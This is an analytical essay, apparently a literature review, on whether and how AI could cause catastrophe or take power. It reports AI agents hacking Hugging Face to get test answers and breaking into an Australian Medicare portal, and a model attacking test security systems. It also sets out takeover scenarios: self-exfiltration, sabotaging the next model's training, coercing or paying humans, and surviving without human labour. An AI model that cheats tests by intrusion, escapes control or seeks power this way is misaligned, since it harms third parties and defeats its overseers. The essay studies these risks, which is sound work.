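His other main reason was that a small difference in ability can produce a huge difference in results. A nuclear chain reaction soon dies down if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing if the figure is 1.001. Similarly, an AI that can hide only 95 percent of a plot from its developers has good reason to behave, because they would catch it, but one that can hide the whole plot may carry it out. Yudkowsky thinks AI could go from doing a modest number of the 100 tasks to doing all of them, without a long period in which people do the last ten.

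Christiano replied that before an AI makes research enormously faster, another will make it twice as fast, and people will use that one. He also expected companies to invest so heavily in AI that few big improvements would be left to stumble on. But he granted that a sudden jump would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then suddenly started to. So slow adoption can mean that society has time to adapt, but it can also mean that a large change will happen once people allow it.

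| Account | World output before catastrophe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Doubles within four years before it first doubles within one | A takeover while growth is still ordinary |
| Yudkowsky | Grows at close to its usual rate until a sudden end | Years of growth near 20 percent with no takeover |
| Kulveit and colleagues | May grow quickly while people's share of it shrinks | AI does most of the work and people keep their influence |

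A boom might also come too late to serve as a warning. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not start to grow much faster until about 1850. Anyone who waited for faster growth before worrying about European conquest would have waited too long. The example shows that power can shift well before growth accelerates, but it is weak evidence of how AI would behave, because the conquests took centuries and the conquerors were people.

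Even a timely warning might not make people stop. If they lose control in the way Christiano describes, they will be getting richer at the time, which is one reason they may disagree about whether anything is wrong.

### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control throughout. Thompson explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that they put AI in the same class as electricity, the car and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

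They distinguish ability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people became powerful through their tools and institutions, and that AI is another tool that can add to this power. Even a very capable AI would gain power of its own only if people gave it some. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the essay, people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and people's work will increasingly consist of directing AI.

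Narayanan and Kapoor also think that powerful AI will spread slowly. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then use it to build products, such as code editors. Next, individuals start to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. AI does good or harm when people use it, so people have many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of these limits lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving itself.

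Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit a crime or whose child is at risk. Most still rely on statistical methods that are decades old. A major reason is safety, since it is hard to test a complicated model for everything it might encounter. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases when hospitals used it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because learning by trial and error would have caused crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and think that audits and monitoring can keep such systems under control.

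AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. Hospitals may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but 76 percent of doctors in one survey used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, cares most about three kinds of user: AI companies, governments and armed forces. METR's findings at Anthropic support its argument about AI companies. The survey of doctors is weaker evidence, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion and then ignores it counts as a user.

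AI Futures Project also rejects the argument that intelligence is too vague a concept to compare. It cites a tongue-in-cheek paper that uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't address the separate point about power, because a very intelligent system could still lack access to anything important. The group agrees that monitoring is useful while AI is close to human level, but expects it to fail against an AI much cleverer than the people who designed the monitoring.

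Narayanan and Kapoor limit their economic argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Organisations adopt AI slowly, but an attacker can use it without first redesigning an organisation, so slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. To protect against misuse, they rely on resilience, such as better software defences for schools and hospitals and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

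A more awkward problem for the view that AI is normal is that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions that Tim Cook made as the head of Apple, according to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* A company could make this change slowly and with careful audits, and the person nominally in charge would still decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of slow adoption, so it does not count against them. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the people whose job is to direct AI would be in control, because they think competition would gradually turn those people's approval into a formality.

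### What the figures for 2026 show

By late 2026 there was enough data to test parts of this view. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

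The effect on profits and output is smaller. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent with the stock market boom that came with it. He calls the signs that AI has made workers more productive "debatable and not large".

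Two studies of programmers help explain the gap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes that each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

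This is what we would expect from Christiano's 100 tasks. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but releases rise by only 30 percent, coding would be a little over a third of the work, and people still do the rest at their old speed. The result also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new abilities take a long time to change what organisations produce. They have the better argument about the economy as a whole. The averages are weaker evidence about AI companies, the users that AI Futures Project considers most important.

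The figures do much less to settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. They show nothing like growth of 19 percent a year, but Christiano did not say when that would start. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth right up to the end, so every ordinary year fits his view, but it fits equally well with the view that there is no danger. Investment is a better test. In 2021 Christiano predicted that spending on AI would become enormous, perhaps trillions of dollars, before AI transformed the world, and Yudkowsky thought this very unlikely. Furman says data centre construction is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, which supports Christiano's prediction about spending.

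None of these numbers measures how much authority people have handed over to AI. An employee who has AI tidy up an email every morning is a daily user, though nothing depends on the result. A bank that lets AI approve loans without review and a bakery that uses it to write advertisements each count as one business using AI. AI use could double without any loss of human control, or stay flat while existing users stopped checking what the AI did.

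Kulveit and colleagues suggest more useful measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. It would also help to know how long a company could operate with its AI switched off, since their argument depends on reliance on AI becoming too hard to reverse.

The firm with 802 developers shows why ordinary productivity figures could be misleading here. If the number of proposed changes doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has half as much time per change. The firm can hire more reviewers, accept quicker reviews or have AI do the reviewing. AI review would probably be the cheapest option, and it would appear in the statistics as a productivity gain.

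## How much harm AI can do through computer networks alone

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption offers little protection against an attacker. It protects no better against an AI agent that enters computer systems nobody told it to enter. Several agents did this in 2026, which provides some evidence of how much harm an AI could do with a network connection and no robots.

### Why software can do damage on a large scale

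Unlike a burglar, who has to visit each house, a program that can break into one computer can try the same attack on millions of others, because copying it takes almost no effort.

Many of those computers also share the same weaknesses, because organisations everywhere use the same few operating systems and web programs. A flaw in one product is present on every machine that runs it. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, reports that some 70 percent of websites and web servers use the programming language PHP.

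Hospitals need these machines to read patients' records, shops need them to take payments, and electricity companies use them to control substations. An attacker can therefore cause physical effects through equipment that other people have already built and connected.

A rough formula for the damage from an attack is

D = M × f × q × L,

where M is the number of machines the attack reaches, f is the share of them that still have the flaw, q is the chance that the attack works on such a machine, and L is the average loss per machine. Cheap copying raises M, shared software raises f, and dependence on networks raises L.

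Past attacks show how large D can get without AI. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the journalist Andy Greenberg reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and it estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million, or about $5,000 to $6,000 per reinstalled machine.

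A month earlier, a program called WannaCry had locked files in hospitals across England and demanded payment. British officials estimated that the attack cost the National Health Service £92 million and led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no increase in deaths at the infected hospitals, though it calls deaths a crude measure of harm to patients.

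Both programs followed fixed instructions, and both relied partly on a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. A capable AI could also look for new flaws, adapt to each victim and try another method when one failed.

### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that roughly 700 agents attacked over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Amodei accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

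During a hacking test set by OpenAI, the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers, and news reports called them "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects the word in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says, adding that it basically cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

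Woodward was speaking in July, when people still thought that only one or two agents were involved. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. That makes it harder to say that the system just did as it was told, but it doesn't show that the agents wanted anything beyond a good score. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whatever the agents wanted, but their goal matters more for predicting what comes next, because an agent that wants the answers to a test has little reason to continue once it has them, unlike one that wants power.

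Woodward's explanation fits an earlier breach less well, because nobody had asked for any hacking in that case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia on 19 June. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for how it had responded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

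The delay is more worrying than the damage. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs, but it didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff first saw the email a day later. An agent that intended harm could have done a great deal in those twelve weeks. Failed attacks can put people on their guard, as Titotal hopes, only if somebody notices them.

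### "Critical" ability

Meanwhile, OpenAI was developing Astra, a model that was better at hacking. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra would have "critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets.

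Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. If Sotala is right that a single crucial capability can be enough for a catastrophe, the ability to find and exploit such flaws is one to worry about.

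The label describes what Astra could do with suitable tools and access, not what it is likely to do. To measure likely behaviour, OpenAI adapted the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident and gave the models an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did. It is encouraging that the more capable model behaved better, but OpenAI had just spent weeks correcting this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence about how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

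People can still try to misuse a model that behaves well. In a test of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further filters and monitors suspicious accounts, but even a high refusal rate can be too low to stop a persistent attacker.

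### Amodei's forecast

Amodei argues that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could turn the whole internet into a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under the hijacker's control), possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

That would be at least 20 times the damage from NotPetya. At Maersk's cost per machine, $300 billion would pay to rebuild 50 to 60 million computers. Billions of devices are online, so the figure isn't absurd. But whoever runs a botnet needs its machines to keep working, so most of the damage would have to come from what the botnet did, such as theft, extortion or knocking services offline. Amodei doesn't show how he reached the figure, so it is better to treat it as an informed worry than as an estimate.

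The dollar figure also requires much less than taking over the entire internet. Computers run different software, many don't accept outside connections, and their owners can disconnect or wipe them. A swarm could overcome some of these obstacles by finding new flaws as fast as people repaired the old ones, and Astra's results make that more plausible than it was a year ago. Keeping the machines would be harder than capturing them, because every large technology company would be using its own AI to try to take them back.

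*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed that the industry should slow down. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the essay a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent estimate, but it doesn't make him wrong. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so his forecast can't be checked yet.

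### What defenders gain

An AI that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that had been in the language for more than a decade. Whittaker explains that researchers had found several bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they remained unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, developed working attacks and reported them to the PHP Foundation.

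Releasing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than expected, although a researcher at one security startup said his team had built a working attack in less than a day. Experts interviewed by Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, said most publicly available attacks worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

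By 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation by then. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but only on decoy servers set up to be easy targets. But the security firm Trail of Bits reportedly had an unreleased attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers.

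In the formula, M was huge, but q was close to zero for the attacks most criminals had, so defenders had time to lower f by installing the fix. If criminals had had an attack like Trail of Bits's on the first day, q would have been high while nearly every server was still vulnerable. The outcome was good largely because Calif found the attack first, and partly because of luck.

The trouble also continued after October. In early November, the headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the attack as "ravaging" servers. Later that month, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another flaw that reopened the route. But by December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. The precautions had caused disruption of their own, as Japanese banks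 and airlines took services offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

AI also helps defenders after a break-in. Hugging Face detected the July attack largely with AI, then used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Safeguards against criminal use can therefore also hinder victims, which is one reason OpenAI planned to give approved defenders access to more of Astra's abilities.

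Finding flaws faster is only part of defence, because people still have to install the fixes. A website's operators can often do that the same afternoon. A hospital may have to test an update for weeks before installing it on a life-support machine, and some old equipment never gets updates. So f may fall most slowly where L is highest. Even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally in finding flaws, attackers could gain an advantage against hospitals and power stations while losing one against websites.

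### How far this is from mass death or lasting control

The incidents of 2026 show that AI systems without bodies can break into computers without authorisation and harm organisations unconnected to the systems' developers. The known damage was tiny compared with NotPetya's, and even the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears would fall far short of Sotala's standard of ten million deaths.

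About 170,000 people die worldwide on an ordinary day. A cyberattack that raised the global death rate by 10 percent would have to last more than a year and a half to kill ten million people, and one that doubled it would have to last about two months. The WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals for about a week, with no measurable increase in deaths. Losing electricity for months would be far more dangerous than losing hospital computers, because water pumps, refrigerators and food deliveries would stop too.

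To kill on that scale through networks alone, an AI would therefore have to black out many countries at once and stop people from restoring power. Electricity companies use different equipment, so an attack that works on one may fail on another, and engineers can bypass hacked computers. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. An attacker who wanted the blackout to last would probably have to destroy large transformers or other parts that take months to replace, in more places than repair crews could handle. The AI could instead use stolen information or money to get people to build a biological weapon, but then the deaths would depend on laboratory work as well as hacking.

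A botnet would give an AI only a small part of what it needs for lasting control. Most hijacked devices would be phones, routers and office computers, which are too weak to run the largest AI models, so the AI would also need to capture data centres and keep their owners from noticing or shutting them down. It would then have to use its control of computers to control people, perhaps by threatening to shut down services they need. The AI would still depend on those people to run the power stations and repair the machines it needed.

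## Whether AI without robots could disempower people

An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a strong reason not to kill them. In the discussion under Gloor's post, Barnett used this dependence to defend his forecast that the first AIs slightly smarter than humans would be relatively safe. His argument has three premises:

1. People maintain the infrastructure that the AI runs on, and without capable robots the AI cannot replace them.
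2. The AI might persuade somebody to make a dangerous virus, but the virus probably wouldn't kill everyone.
3. If people caught the AI, they could shut it down, because it would lose any physical contest.

Barnett concluded that a rational AI would not attack before capable robots existed. He expected at least a few years between the first such AIs and the mass production of dexterous robots. He anticipated the objections that an AI could manipulate humans on a large scale, become radically superintelligent within months, or quickly invent destructive nanotechnology, but he thought they were all weak.

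Neither this argument nor Nintil's similar point about pandemics applies to an AI that wants everyone dead and doesn't care about surviving. *Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, also considers this case. Such an AI might fail to kill everyone and still kill most people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Barnett was writing, guessed that a motivated team of humans could design a virus that killed more than 90 percent of humanity, but that killing over 99 percent was probably out of reach until robots could do most physical work. Another participant doubted the 90 percent figure, because people facing extinction would respond with far more discipline than they did to Covid. If Habryka is right, an AI could kill over seven billion people even if Barnett is correct about extinction.

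### Killing people, coercing them and ruling them

An AI that wanted power would need robots only if it killed everyone, because it would then have to replace all the labour it depended on. It might prefer to keep people alive. It could coerce them, so that they kept working out of fear, or rule with their cooperation, so that they worked for wages or because they thought it governed well.

Habryka's main objection to Barnett was that an AI can have very large effects by convincing people to do things, and could run a company the size of a country without any progress in robotics. Barnett agreed that AI would have a large impact but did not think this amounted to a catastrophic risk. Running a huge company would not give an AI lasting control, because a manager's power depends on owners, courts and police who could take it away. But it would put the AI in a good position to seek lasting control.

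Byrnes makes a similar point about Stalin, who became a dictator with ordinary human intelligence and charisma. A critic replied that Stalin already held a powerful post as General Secretary of the Communist Party, and spent years making alliances and strategically breaking them. The example supports Byrnes's point about robots, because no dictator rules by personal strength. It also suggests that taking power this way requires time and a position that other people recognise. An AI would have such a position only if people gave it one, as Kulveit and colleagues fear they will.

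Coercion might be quicker. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, gives the example of the Netherlands in May 1940. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the country of 9 million surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The same ratio worldwide would mean about a million deaths, a tenth of Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe.

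But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country, guard what it had taken and arrest anyone who resisted. An AI without robots would need human soldiers and police to do those things. Its workers would also be hard to control, because a technician forced by threats to maintain a data centre is well placed to sabotage it.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that an AI could find enough willing helpers. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023), he argues that people trust old friends more than strangers and are easier to persuade face to face, while an AI has no friends or family and cannot meet anyone in person. Lee thinks it might trick some people into sending money but would struggle to find conspirators who would keep a secret for months or years.

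One of Lee's readers answered that an AI doesn't need loyal conspirators, because it could take over systems whose instructions millions of people already follow. The staff of an automated warehouse, for example, pack whatever items the computer assigns, and drivers follow directions from an app. Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how anyone would get from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to taking over the world. An AI could get a lot of work done by deceiving people, but deception is a poor basis for permanent rule, because people may stop obeying once they find out.

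An AI without a body might do better by paying people than by deceiving them. In the comments on Understanding AI, a reader pointed out that anyone with a remote job can use the wages to hire people in cities they will never visit. Lee responded by imagining an AI that has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers and tries to build an army. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Its employees would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. If it chose a remote island, it would first have to build ports and airports. Small secret workshops could make guns, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

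This is a convincing argument against a secret army, but an AI might not need one. A government could put AI in charge of its army's drones, or come to rely on AI for military decisions. Lee considers this one of the most plausible existential risks from AI, and wants human operators to keep control of military hardware.

### Power an AI could gain before it had robots

Greenblatt's reply to Barnett describes how AIs might gain substantial power without being wildly smarter than people in any important field. It assumes that the AIs are badly misaligned and that nobody has taken thorough precautions against them.

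An AI might copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and earn money there. It could do work that AI companies avoid, such as cybercrime. It might also undercut them on legitimate work because, unlike them, it would not have to recover the cost of training models. It could then ally with a rogue state to gain access to soldiers, engineers and territory.

The AI could instead stay inside the company. Copies running there without supervision could interfere with the training of the next model, or use computing power meant for experiments to train a more capable model than the company intended. The company's staff would keep the data centres running without knowing they were helping a rogue AI.

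Greenblatt acknowledges that the AI would still lack physical control, which might leave it vulnerable, and that an escaped AI would probably have much less money than the leading companies. The danger would be greater if people needed to slow down because they no longer trusted their newest systems. A rogue AI might not slow down, so people would have to disable it or race against it, perhaps using models they suspected were misaligned.

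In another reply in the exchange, a participant guessed that Barnett was probably right as long as companies took precautions about as costly and difficult as the ones Google uses to keep its services secure and reliable. The participant was not confident that they would. OpenAI did not notice for weeks that an agent had broken into an Australian government website, which suggests that this doubt was reasonable.

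### What has to keep working for a year

Habryka's and Greenblatt's scenarios depend on people continuing to work. If those people died or refused to work for a year, an AI would still need electricity, cooling, spare parts and perhaps new chips.

Electricity would probably run out first. Lee expects the internet to stop working quickly if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, because large staffs constantly repair these services. The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered that solar panels can last indefinitely without attention, and that nuclear and hydroelectric plants can run unattended for weeks or months. Some data centres have their own power stations, and an AI would need only one working site to rebuild from.

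Lee and Gwern could both be right, because the public grid might collapse within days while a few isolated sites kept running. Those sites would support far fewer AIs, though. Suppose a server with eight AI chips uses 12 kilowatts, including cooling. A solar farm with a capacity of 5 megawatts produces about 1 megawatt on average. With enough batteries, it could run about 80 of these servers, or 640 chips, while a large data centre has hundreds of thousands of chips.

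Cooling is harder to maintain without hands. Fans and pumps wear out, filters clog, and chips shut down when they overheat. An AI could run a few chips at low power to make the equipment last longer, but it could not clean a filter or replace a pump.

By contrast, an AI would hardly need new chips to survive the first year. If 10 percent of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 90 percent would be left after one year, about 35 percent after ten, and half a percent after fifty. The lack of a chip factory would therefore be a serious obstacle to lasting control.

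Byrnes thinks an AI could survive without people, even if it started with very little equipment. He imagines that everyone suddenly dies, leaving an AI as clever as von Neumann running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty buildings, and each new chip and panel can run another copy of the AI. The robots also repair each other and build more robots from scavenged parts. A critic objected that the power grid would fail within days or weeks. That is a good objection if the AI needs a large data centre, but Byrnes's AI gets its power from its own solar panel.

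The bigger problem is the robots' reliability. Suppose either robot can repair the other in a day, with all the parts available, and the AI loses if both are broken at once. If each robot breaks down about once a week, both will be broken at once after about a month. If each breaks down about once a year, it will take about 180 years. A larger team would last longer, but repairs would take longer whenever a part was missing. Byrnes's scenario is therefore plausible with durable robots and much less so with fragile ones. The scenario also doesn't show that an AI with no robots could survive.

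| Reply to Barnett | Who does the physical work | After a year without willing human labour |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka: persuade or pay people | Employees and contractors | Fails unless the AI can coerce people |
| Greenblatt: escape and find allies | The allies' workers | Fails unless the allies can coerce people |
| Greenblatt: influence the next model | The AI company's staff | Fails unless the next model has robots |
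| Gwern: use sites that run unattended | Nobody | May have power, but cannot make repairs |
| Byrnes: scavenge with two robots | The robots | Could survive if the robots are reliable |

An AI without robots would therefore need people's labour to keep running much beyond a year. That supports Barnett's first premise, but it doesn't rule out an AI getting that labour by paying or threatening people.

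### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the research organisation RAND, examines whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They considered whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count catastrophes that left survivors.

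They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, they thought some people would probably survive. They could not rule out extinction through disease, but it would be very hard to achieve. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

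Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but much more powerful greenhouse gases might not. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers said that deliberately mass-producing such gases was a true extinction threat and might refute their hypothesis, but that it was unclear how AI would help to bring this about.

The team concluded that AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating without human maintainers. The last requirement is close to Barnett's first premise. The Sociable reports that in the pandemic scenario, the researchers expected the infrastructure AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died.

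The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligence might think of a method RAND's team had not considered. It might, but any method that killed the workforce would leave the AI with the same maintenance problem. The Observatory's stronger objection is that an AI could take control first, with far fewer deaths, and then make people expendable at its own pace. It could even order them to build the robots that would replace them. RAND's study is good evidence that extinction would be difficult to cause directly, but it didn't test whether an AI could first take power and keep people working.

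The study also leaves open how easily people could stop an AI once they had caught it. Vox points out that its copies could be running in many data centres, so stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines drastic options: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI deployed against the rogue one.

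People would probably win a contest like that, because an AI without robots could not repair its computers. But they might lose hospital care, payments and food deliveries meanwhile, so a government might prefer to negotiate. Planning ahead would make shutdown easier. RAND also ran exercises on how the United States should respond to a global cyberattack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any crisis.

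### How long it would take to replace human labour

Lee calls his position "physicalism". He finds it plausible that AI will improve itself until it surpasses people at mental work, but he argues that controlling the world also takes workers, infrastructure and natural resources, none of which an AI would start with. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb possible. But building one took the Manhattan Project, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it.

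Szilard's example shows that a brilliant idea can persuade a government to supply workers and money, but is not enough to give its inventor power. An AI could be in a better position than Szilard if the government needed its help to operate what it had designed.

Like titotal, Lee thinks the need for physical tests would slow an AI's inventions. In the comments on Understanding AI, a reader replied that engineers build new kinds of skyscraper without first seeing several prototypes collapse, because they have good models of how buildings behave. The need for tests therefore depends on how well people already understand the technology, so an AI that used familiar machines would need fewer tests.

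*Contra EY* predicts that AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies. The estimate comes largely from the history of inventions. The Wright brothers built a successful aeroplane in four years, but mass production took another 23. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years to get from the laboratory to mass manufacture. Humans have also worked much faster when they could build on earlier work, as when Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War.

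These cases only weakly support a minimum of 30 years, because inventors often waited for money, customers or other inventions, and because robots and chip factories already exist. *Contra EY* makes a better argument that production depends on many things working together. Even a pencil requires wood, graphite, lacquer, metal and rubber from different parts of the world, and people and machines to transport them. No factory runs entirely without people, and switching a highly automated one to a different product requires physical changes. A chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make even when the right factory is already running.

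An AI would also need the kind of unwritten know-how Ball describes at TSMC. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that AI companies badly need more chips, so it would be profitable to train AI to do what those workers do. A sufficiently general AI might also be able to work out the rest by trial and error.

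Byrnes adds that an AI could settle for a much simpler chip industry, drawing circuits with electron-beam machines that are slow but far easier to build than today's best equipment. No company could afford enough of them to compete, but an AI without competitors wouldn't need to make a profit. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that an AI would have to reproduce the whole modern supply chain. The AI would still need many years of power and reliable robots first.

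The quickest way for an AI to get a supply chain that doesn't need people may be to let people build it. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes a future in which countries convert car factories to make robots, much as they converted factories to make weapons in wartime. Governments would have strong economic and military reasons to build the robots. Superintelligences would control them, and at first might also coach unskilled workers over the phone. On this account, people would end Barnett's period of safety themselves, and a patient AI would have no reason to attack before then.

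### Robots in 2026

In 2026, robots were nowhere near able to replace the people AI depends on. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, but most stay in one place and repeat a narrow task. Humanoid robots are more flexible but much rarer. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra puts their production in the thousands or tens of thousands and says they are not very useful yet. Cotra and Lee both guess that it would take tens of millions of people to keep an AI population going.

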